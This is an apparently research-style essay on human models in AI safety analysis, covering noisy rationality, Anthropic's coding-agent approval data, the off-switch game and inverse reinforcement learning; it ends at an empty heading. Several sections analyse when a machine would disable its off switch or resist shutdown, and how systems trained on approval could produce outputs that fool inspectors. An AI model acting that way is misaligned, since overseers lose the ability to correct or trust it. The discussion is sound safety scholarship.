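# Do Models of AI Systems Need Empirical Models of People?

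## Where do people enter a model of an AI system?

A model of an AI system is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings, such as a diagram, equations or a simulation. Researchers build these models to predict what the system will do and what effects that will have, often before the system exists. Many of these models include a person who sets the system's goals, judges its output, acts on its advice or bargains with it. The prediction then depends on a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each action the person might take in each situation. Researchers can estimate that rule from data about real people or assume it.

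Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed 46 papers from four AI conferences between 2020 and 2023 in which an AI system plans or acts around people. Many of the papers built fixed assumptions about people into their methods instead of modelling them explicitly. Tulli and colleagues thought this was limiting in principle but effective in the scenarios those papers considered. Only a handful of the papers included a study with human users, and a minority drew on social science.

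### From rewards to behaviour

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares the main proposals for building safe advanced AI by drawing each one as a graph. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions and others for the quantity it maximizes. Arrows show what causes what, and what information the system has when it decides. A researcher can use the graph to work out what the system has both a reason and the means to influence, without knowing the details of how engineers will train it.

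A *reward function* describes numerically how much an agent values each outcome or action. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The graphs derive the system's policy from its reward function by assuming that the system picks whatever brings the most reward. Everitt and colleagues concede that a finished system may run a fixed policy and receive no reward, but they expect it to act as if it were still collecting some. A human model is also a policy, which the researcher ascribes to a person, but predicting behaviour from reward is less reliable for people because they make mistakes.

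### Four roles for a person

A person can be the source of the system's goals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a household robot that finds the shoes lined up at the entrance. Someone must have put them that way, so the robot can infer that the people in the house care about keeping them lined up. If someone switches the robot off, it can infer that the person would rather it stand still than do what it was about to do. Both inferences need a human model in which people act roughly in line with what they want, so the robot would draw a false conclusion if someone hit the switch by accident.

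A person can also judge the system's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI systems, people rate or compare examples of the system's behaviour, and it learns to produce what they favour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes evaluators who watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Their goals were sound, but they sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A model of this training process has to include what the judge believes the machine has done, but Tulli and colleagues found that few papers model people's beliefs about the machine at all.

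People also enter the model as users of the system's advice. Suppose a system earns reward for accurate forecasts of share prices, and it forecasts that a share will be worthless in a week. If traders trust it enough, they sell, the company fails, and the forecast comes true. Everitt and colleagues use this example to show that a system that only answers questions can still have an incentive to change the world. The strength of that incentive depends on how traders respond, because a forecast that everyone ignores doesn't move prices.

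Finally, the person may be a counterpart with their own goals. Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022), imagines a self-driving car that stops on the highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian is about to cross. People may learn that it always stops and start crossing highways, and children may step out just to make it brake. Even if a designer had accurately recorded how pedestrians behaved before such cars existed, the car would then change that behaviour.

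One person often fills several of these roles. A programmer using a coding assistant sets its task, checks the result and later relies on it, and the model of the programmer needs a separate part for each activity.

### Best response and equilibrium

Game theory can model the people an AI system interacts with without using data about their behaviour. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other players do. For a pedestrian in a hurry, crossing is a best response to a car that always stops. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

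*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the game of Chicken to model conflict between AI systems or the people behind them. Two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. Swerving is the best response to a driver who will not swerve (−1 beats −10), and driving on is the best response to one who will (1 beats 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently drives on with probability one in ten. Both actions are then worth −0.1 on average, so neither driver gains by switching, and they crash in one in a hundred meetings.

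So assuming that people play an equilibrium leaves three possible predictions, and the payoffs alone are not enough to choose between them. Custom, reputation or what a driver sees through the windscreen might determine which equilibrium is played. Experiments are needed to establish whether people play equilibria at all, and they have found many departures.

### Noisy rationality

For a person who chooses among options without a strategic opponent, the usual human model is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often, but not always:

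P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and β (beta) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how reliably they choose well. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options turns it into a probability.

If an evaluator compares two chatbot answers, a good one worth 2 to her and a poor one worth 1, then with β = 0.5 she picks the good answer with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0.5)), or about 62%. With β = 5 the probability is exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(5)), or about 99.3%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. Only the difference between the two values matters, so answers worth 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

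The formula has a justification besides convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for good enough, making choices that on average fall short of the best by a fixed margin. Many ways of choosing fit that description, and noisy rationality is the one that assumes the least beyond it (it has maximum entropy). A wider margin means a lower β.

Researchers seldom measure β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as standard in learning from human feedback, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the common version for pairwise comparisons sets it to 1. The survey also describes a variant in which the evaluator follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, which caps her accuracy at 95% when she chooses between two answers, however obvious the choice. In *The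 Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), robots that assumed too high a β inferred the goals of error-prone people poorly but with great confidence.

Even with a better value of β, the formula treats errors as random, while real people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a human model that allows for such systematic errors. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behavior better than the standard formula did.

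### Three ways in which behaviour is ambiguous

Getting a human model from data is hard because several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval in its original default mode before it runs a command or changes a file. A programmer might click "approve" without reading the request for any of several reasons.

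The same click fits different mixes of goal and error. She may care more about speed than about the small risk of damage, and so want to click. Or she may care a great deal about safety but have stopped paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Noisy rationality does not distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests. If she approves at that rate, the formula requires β times the value gap between approving and refusing to equal about 3.5. This could mean a gap of 3.5 with β = 1, where she strongly prefers to approve but chooses carelessly, or a gap of 0.5 with β = 7, where she has only a slight preference but chooses precisely. Observing more clicks of the same sort cannot show which is correct, and researchers have proved a general version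 of this point.

Two theories can also fit everything observed so far but predict different things in a new situation. Perhaps the programmer glances at each request and approves it because she sees that it is routine, or perhaps she clicks by reflex. Both theories predict that she will approve nearly all harmless requests, but they make different predictions about a harmful one. Anthropic ran roughly that test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

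That is bad news for the first theory, though it does not establish the second. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a ruined project would have cost them nothing, and some may not have recognized the command as dangerous. A programmer who clicks through requests in a sandbox might still read them on her employer's servers. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent puts to them, so they do push back on some things. Perhaps plans get more attention, or perhaps they more often deserve rejection. (The company published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.)

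Programmers also differ from one another, and the same programmer behaves differently as circumstances change. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission requests bypassed. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people at different points rather than following anyone over time. Still, a human model that gives every user a 13.6% chance of catching the danger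 would underestimate how often people catch it early in a session and greatly overestimate how often they catch it near the end of a long one.

Some models of people allow for change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the noisy-rationality formula but replaces the true value of each option with the person's current estimate, which approaches the true value as the person learns. This covers a newcomer learning what the commands do. It fits fatigue less well, since a tired user performs worse over time.

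### The researcher's model and the system's model

The programmer's behaviour matters to a researcher who wants to predict what the agent will end up doing. The agent may also have its own model of her, separate from the researcher's. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) collects many models of human operators that engineers use in simulations and formal proofs to check the safety of human-machine systems. The machines themselves do not need to contain these models. By contrast, the designers of the household robot that reasons about shoes wrote noisy rationality into it, so they and the robot use the same model of people.

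Whatever a chatbot's language model represents about users comes from training, and nobody writes it down, so researchers have to look for it. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a user's attributes from the model's internal activity. Probes on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a classifier using only word and letter patterns in the conversations, without a language model, does about as well. Since the wording alone is enough to predict the attributes, the probes' high accuracy cannot establish whether the chatbot had formed a representation of its user.

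Changing the representation and watching the output is better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took two copies of a language model, showed a conversation to one and asked the other multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained a bridge of 128 numbers between the copies until the second gave the same answers as the first. Editing those numbers in Llama-3.1-8B switched the model's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, against 13% for a random edit of the same size. The edits also switched answers about other attributes 37% of the time. They affected the model's ordinary behaviour too. Lowering the user's inferred income produced suggestions for cheaper travel, and changing the user's inferred intent altered whether the model refused an identically worded harmful request.

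An AI system's model of people can have its own errors. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at 0.48. The models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

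The error can also concern what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to describe the person behind each of many requests for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the replies. Adjusting the internal activity linked to such assumptions changed how much the models flattered the user, although strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity unexpectedly increased the flattery. People seek objective information more often when they ask an AI a question than when they ask another person the same question. A researcher could therefore describe these users correctly and still mispredict the chatbot's replies, because they depend on its own assumption about the users.

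## When does a conclusion about an AI system depend on the assumed person?

A researcher can check whether a conclusion depends on the assumed person by assuming a different person and working out the answer again. If the conclusion is the same for a careful user and a careless one, nobody needs to find out which is more common, but if it reverses, it is a guess until someone measures how people behave.

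### The argument for studying people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that only experiments with people can settle some uncertainties in AI safety. The paper considers a plan to train AI systems on people's answers to a very large number of questions about which actions and outcomes are better. If people always answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But people have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and some questions need more thought than anyone can give them. The quality of their answers also depends on the form of the question. Someone might answer poorly when asked only which of two options they prefer, and better after hearing an argument for one of them (or worse, if the argument is misleading). Researchers cannot find out which form works better by studying the learning algorithm, because the result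 depends on the psychology of the people answering.

Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems. In one scheme for supervising advanced AI, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. People could fill all three roles, which was necessary because language models in 2019 could not argue well enough for a realistic test. Irving and Askell suspected that such schemes would help a judge above some threshold of ability reach better answers than she could alone, but would amplify the biases of a judge below it. They didn't know which side of the threshold people fall on. Models can argue now, but it is still uncertain whether human judges are good enough.

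The designer of a training process does not need a complete theory of human behaviour, because the designer can select the judges, train them, and drop the kinds of question that people answer badly. Most social scientists, by contrast, want results that hold for people in everyday life. It may also be enough for the designer to learn that one method works better than another. Irving and Askell expect such comparisons to carry over to future AI systems more reliably than absolute scores. They worry most that a scheme that does not work will pass an experiment, perhaps because the people who played the dishonest systems were bad at lying.

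Clifton makes a similar case about bargaining and conflict. AI systems may take their goals from people, or people may use AI tools against one another. In both cases, human responses help determine whether the parties cooperate. Game-theoretic predictions of those responses are often wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject unfair ones. An AI system that assumed people would accept any offer above zero, and made its offers accordingly, would often get nothing.

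Theory can correctly predict the direction of an effect without predicting its size. Clifton cites an experiment by Quek in which players of a war game went to war much more often when they could not make binding agreements. Theorists would expect more wars, but they have to observe people to learn how many more. Clifton also wants to know when people believe a machine's threats and promises, how higher stakes change their behaviour, and how deeply they expect a machine to reason. Some of the answers may not last, since people's attitudes could shift as they get used to dealing with machines.

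### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine is considering an action that might help or harm her. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine aims only to do what is good for her. She knows how good the action is but cannot write her preferences down, so the machine can only estimate the action's value to her.

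If she never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because she will allow the action if it helps and stop it if it harms. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both outcomes, even if it assigns 99% to the action being good. The machine therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

Now suppose she presses the switch at random, regardless of the action's value. Her choice carries no information, so waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. Only the person has changed, not the machine or the rules.

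Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They went on to analyse a person who follows noisy rationality. If the machine's estimate of the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

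σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine waits if the result is positive. An uncertain machine has more reason to wait, and so does one whose overseer responds strongly to the difference between good and bad actions. A designer could exaggerate the machine's uncertainty to make it wait more often, but it would then be less useful to its owner.

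Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that normal distributions and noisy rationality are often unnatural assumptions. They noted that a person with two options can err only by picking the worse one. So two probabilities describe her errors, whatever their cause: the probability that she stops a good action and the probability that she allows a bad one.

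### A worked case

Let the action be worth +V with probability p and −V otherwise, and let the person err with probability e in both situations. The average value of acting at once is

pV − (1 − p)V = V(2p − 1)

If the machine waits, it gains V when the action is good and she correctly allows it, and loses V when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it. The average value of waiting is

p(1 − e)V − (1 − p)eV = V(p − e)

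Waiting is better than acting if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. With p = 0.9, the values are:

| Person's error rate | Act at once | Wait for the person | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.05 | 0.80V | 0.85V | 0 |
| e = 0.20 | 0.80V | 0.70V | 0 |

The machine should wait for a person who errs 5% of the time but act without waiting for one who errs 20% of the time. The dividing line is 10%, which is how often the machine would be wrong if it always acted. The result therefore depends on the person's error rate, which someone has to measure on the kind of decision the machine would hand to her. As machines become more accurate, people must also be more accurate to be worth waiting for. At p = 0.99, the machine would be wrong only 1% of the time, so it should not wait for someone who errs 2% of the time.

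In real decisions the stakes are rarely equal, and people may be better at one half of the task than the other. Let G be the average gain from a good action and L the average loss from a bad one. Waiting is then better than acting when

(1 − p) × (share of bad actions she stops) × L > p × (share of good actions she stops) × G

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she blocks. The figures from Anthropic's coding agent show how much the catch rate can matter. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. At the 17% catch rate from early in a session, asking for approval does more good than harm if a dangerous command does at least 180 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. At the 5% rate from late in a session, it must do about 600 times as much. The harm from a wiped database could easily exceed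 either threshold. Neither calculation counts the time users spend on approvals.

The machine acts on its own estimate of her error rate, but the outcome depends on the true rate. If she errs 5% of the time but the machine estimates 20%, it will bypass her and do worse than if it had waited. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey on how a machine with wrong assumptions about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even though its designers built it to defer.

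Errors in the machine's confidence matter as well. Suppose it estimates p at 0.9 when p is actually 0.6, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine will act, which is worth 0.2V on average, although waiting for the person would have been worth 0.4V. So if the machine is overconfident, a person who seems too unreliable to consult may still be worth consulting.

The off-switch result has other conditions too. If the machine can learn about the person's preferences elsewhere, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. A machine that has seen evidence she lacks may expect her to make the wrong call, however careful she is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result also assumes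 a machine that is already trying to serve the person, and building one is a difficult open problem.

Some researchers have looked for designs that accept shutdown without this reasoning. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it does not resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks a small set of goals in strict order of priority, and proves that a machine with those goals accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation. A machine designed in either way can leave the switch alone without being unsure of what she wants. But this helps only if she presses the switch at the right times, so the safety of the arrangement still depends on her error rate.

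### Guarantees against any opponent

Conclusions from the off-switch game are sensitive to human error by construction, but many other conclusions are not, and some hold no matter what the person does. Suppose an AI system guards two accounts, one with $2 million and the other with $1 million, and can watch only one at a time. A thief picks an account and empties it if the system is watching the other. The bank loses what the thief gains, so this is a two-player *zero-sum game*.

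If the system watches the larger account two-thirds of the time, at random, a thief who goes for that account takes $2 million with probability one-third. A thief who goes for the smaller one takes $1 million with probability two-thirds. The average loss is about $667,000 either way. If the system divided its attention differently, a thief who chose the right account would take more on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a strategy with a guarantee like this, and that a skilled opponent can prevent the player from doing any better. This result is called the *minimax theorem*.

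The bank therefore does not need to know how thieves think, which helps when the opponent is hidden, unusual or trying to mislead researchers. But it gives up the chance to exploit predictable behaviour. If thieves always went for the larger account, the system could watch that one constantly and lose nothing. Data about thieves could save the bank up to $667,000 per attempt, at the risk of losing $1 million to the first thief who noticed that the smaller account was unwatched.

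The guarantee also covers only the moves in the model, and a thief might make one that isn't, such as bribing an employee. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises this problem about AI systems. The economist Carroll showed that paying a worker a fixed share of what they produce is the best contract when the employer doesn't know what actions the worker can take. But the proof assumes that none of those actions could severely harm the employer, and researchers can't assume that about an advanced AI system.

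Most people who deal with AI systems are not their opponents, and worst-case planning works less well when interests overlap. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, a machine that always swerves never gets less than −1, but it gets −1 every time once people learn to drive on. If people swerved more than nine times in ten, the machine would do better on average by driving on, though with a small chance of a crash. The loss from worst-case planning can also be large in coordination games, where both players gain by matching each other's choices.

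Even in a zero-sum game, the payoffs can depend on how a person behaves. Two AI debaters competing for a human judge's verdict are playing a zero-sum game, and each can plan for the strongest possible opponent. But working out what that opponent would say requires knowing which arguments persuade the judge.

### Actions that are best whatever the person does

An action is *dominant* if it is the best choice whatever the other player does. In Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better against a cooperator (0 beats −1) and against another defector (−2 beats −3). An AI system that plays this game once and cares only about its own payoff will defect, so a researcher can predict its choice without a model of the human it plays against.

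That conclusion is stronger than one based on an equilibrium, because it doesn't require either player to predict the other correctly. But few situations have a dominant action. Chicken has none, and the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer has one when the players expect to meet again, since a person might punish defection in later rounds. Predicting whether she would, and for how long, requires knowledge of how people behave.

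Dominance is less reliable for predicting the person. Rejecting a positive offer in the ultimatum game always costs the responder money, yet people do it. They may care about fairness as well as money, so that rejecting an insulting offer is the better choice for them. A researcher using dominance doesn't need to know what people believe about the other player, but still has to find out what they want, including how much they value fairness, before working out which action is dominant.

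### Bounds on human error

Sometimes a rough limit on how often people err is enough to decide what a machine should do. In the worked case with p = 0.9, the machine should wait for anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. A study that placed the error rate between 2% and 8% would support the same conclusion as an exact measurement, and it wouldn't need to establish whether the errors came from fatigue, bias or ignorance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting research on machines whose behaviour works well for a whole class of human policies, and a limit on the error rate describes such a class.

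A group can sometimes meet a bound that its members fail individually. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three people each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs 10.4% of the time, which is slightly too often for the machine to wait. With five people the figure is about 5.8%, and waiting becomes the better choice. If each person is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the group worse than its members. If all five are looking at the same misleading screen, they may make the same mistake, and the group then errs about as often as one person would.

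A bound is still a claim about people, and one that looks reasonable can be badly wrong. A designer might have assumed that programmers would stop at least half of all dangerous commands, but Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven. A very cautious bound avoids that mistake but may be too weak to support any useful conclusion, because none holds for overseers who are wrong half the time.

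It is also hard to know which cases the bound has to cover. Irving and Askell expect advanced systems to produce plausible but wrong answers whose errors people do not notice, even without intending to deceive, because training rewards whatever the judge approves. An overseer who errs on 5% of ordinary answers could err far more often on the answers that such a system learns to give. To support a proof that assumes a 5% error rate, researchers would then have to test people on those answers, which are harder to collect than ordinary ones.

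### Questions in which no person acts

Researchers may not need a model of people to find out whether a training algorithm settles on a stable policy, or how two AI systems will bargain with each other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2024) proposes a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the players that game theorists usually study.

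Unlike people, AI systems may be able to read each other's code. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both programs follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two copies cooperate and get −1 each. An owner who submitted a different program would face a defector and get −2 at best, so neither owner has a reason to switch. We can therefore show, without using any facts about human psychology, that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between these programs, although both would defect if they had to choose without seeing each other's code.

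Researchers can also run the AI systems and watch them, which is usually cheaper than recruiting people, but they still have to choose how to model them. For example, UK AISI lists as an open problem which solution concept (a rule for predicting the outcomes of a game) suits AI systems that can make credible commitments. Data on human players isn't enough to settle that question.

The conclusions apply only while people do not affect the process. Engineers who watch a training run and stop it when the results look bad are part of the process, as are evaluators whose ratings supply the reward. Two AI delegates might also reach an agreement that the people they represent refuse to honour. A model of the delegates alone can predict the agreement and still fail to predict the refusal.

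People can also influence how AI systems behave without taking part in the interaction. Clifton asks whether AI systems that train together will learn to bargain as humans do, for example by accepting a loss to punish unfairness. If they did, behavioural experiments on people might predict their behaviour better than classical game theory. Systems that learn from human writing could learn such behaviour more directly. Researchers can test the systems to find out whether they have, but someone who assumed ideal players because no humans were present could reach the wrong conclusion.

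### AI systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge researchers to put more effort into building safe, highly capable AI without human models. They use "human model" for anything the AI system itself learns about what people want, approve of or tend to do.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about inspecting an AI system's output. Suppose a system designs a transit network and engineers review the design. If the system has no information about what impresses engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the system optimized it for approval. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge. They concede that the problem never disappears entirely, because engineers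 who keep rejecting and rebuilding a system until they like its output are also selecting for designs that fool them, though more slowly.

They also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which would probably be less terrible if the objective were about puzzles than if it were about human welfare. A good psychological model of people makes them easier to manipulate. If a system accurately represents and cares about human values, outsiders could try to influence it by threatening what people value. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

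Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that their proposal is hard to carry out. A transit network exists for passengers, so even stating the task without describing people is difficult. An abstract puzzle can carry traces of whoever designed it. They suggest that a system trained in a virtual world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. However, today's most capable systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

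Critics reply that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much. Picking out the useful behaviours from the immense range open to a system takes a great deal of information about what people want, and that information amounts to a human model. A developer who went without it would end up with a weaker product than its competitors, unless they all agreed to do the same. The critics also doubt the inspection argument, since a design that satisfies people's preferences must already reflect some information about those preferences. And if people supervise how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, the system is likely to learn about them, so preventing this would mean giving up that supervision as a safeguard.

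One argument for the proposal holds up better against these replies. It may be very hard to distinguish a system reasoning about people to help them from one reasoning about how to manipulate them, but much easier to detect that a system designing transistors has started thinking about people at all. A monitor could then treat any such thought as a warning sign. This would work only for tasks like physics and engineering, and some critics agree that AI development should favour those tasks over sales and marketing.

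In the off-switch game, the machine leaves its off switch enabled because it treats the person's decision as evidence about what is good for her. A machine without any model of people could not make that inference, so its designers would need some other way to make it accept shutdown.

The researcher has to know something about people regardless of what the system knows. Human engineers inspect the transit design, and how much weight their approval deserves depends on how often they approve bad designs. The inspection argument already depends on the assumption that a bad design that impresses these engineers can be easier to produce than a good one. Anyone who wants to predict which lines passengers will crowd onto and which they will avoid once the network opens will also need data on passengers, even if the system that drew the map had none.

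## Can a person's goals be inferred from behaviour alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function, and the system learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse methods are useful when engineers cannot write down what a person wants, or when a machine should do better than the person it learns from. For example, a car that inferred where a clumsy driver wanted to go could find a better way there instead of copying her driving.

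Inferring a person's goals from behaviour starts with a model of how people choose. Suppose a commuter can take a toll road or a free road, and she takes the toll road on 73 of 100 days. If a machine models her as noisily rational with β = 1, her choices are best explained by her valuing the toll road about 1 unit more than the free road, because exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) is about 73%.

Even a correct model of how a person's goals lead to her choices leaves some ambiguity about those goals. Suppose a driver prefers a toll road to another road. Her choices show only how much more she values the toll road, not how much she values each road. That ambiguity is harmless, but her choices may also leave unclear whether she likes the toll road because it is fast or because it is quiet. The machine could find out by observing which road she takes when roadworks make the toll road slow but leave it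 quiet.

Earlier researchers proved that observing a person in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a method for choosing the environments, which in their tests needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Their main guarantees assume that the person chooses optimally apart from random noise, and that the amount of noise is known.

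### Planners and rewards

Systematic mistakes create an ambiguity that no number of new environments will remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, the process, errors included, that turns her goals into actions. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π:

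p(R) = π

The machine has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it has an exact description of what the person would do in every situation, so its failure cannot be due to a lack of data.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. Its Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore can't, by itself, rule out any reward function.

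### A two-state example

Take the programmer who approves a coding agent's requests, and reduce her world to two states. In one the request is harmless, and in the other it is dangerous. She can approve or refuse, and the machine knows that she approves both. At least four accounts fit:

| Account | Harmless request: value of approving / refusing | Dangerous request: value of approving / refusing | Planner |
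|---|---|---|---|
| Careful goals, no attention | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Approves everything |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Approves everything |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the action with the highest value |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the action with the lowest value |

Most people would probably favour the account in which she wants to block dangerous commands but has stopped reading the requests. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three *degenerate*, and the same constructions work for any policy. An indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are, so the rewards can all be zero. A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it fits if every action she takes is worth 1 and every other action 0. Reversing both the greedy planner and its rewards leaves her behaviour unchanged, which gives the anti-greedy account, in which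 she hates approving requests and always does what she hates.

The accounts imply conflicting actions for an assistant. It should block the dangerous command if she is careful but inattentive, and run it if she is greedy. If she is anti-greedy, it should block the harmless command as well. If she is indifferent, nothing the assistant does matters to her.

*Regret* measures the cost of serving the wrong goals. It is the value of the best policy under the true reward function, minus the value of the policy that the machine follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and others proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the machine follows, there is some reward function R for which

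Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function)

In the example, suppose values range from −1 to 1 and the assistant answers both requests on her behalf. At worst, it gets −1 on each request when it could have had 1, for a total regret of 4. If it always approves, it risks that full regret, because she might value refusing at 1 and approving at −1. Tossing a coin for each request cuts the worst case to 2, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less. An assistant that decides by coin toss is useless, but her behaviour gives it no grounds for doing anything else.

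### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). The degenerate accounts are very simple by this measure.

Any pair that fits her behaviour also describes it, since applying the planner to the rewards produces that behaviour. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that describes the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce a degenerate pair, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit.

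A realistic account needs much more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Likewise, in the smaller two-state example, if the programmer approves everything, her careful goals lengthen the description without improving its predictions, so a preference for simplicity favours deleting them.

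Simplicity provably cannot separate a realistic account of a person's goals from its exact opposite. Reversing both the rewards and the planner, which turns rewards into actions, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

Program length depends on the programming language, but only someone who already knew the true pair could deliberately design a language in which it has the shortest description. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still admit mixtures, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

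### Normative assumptions

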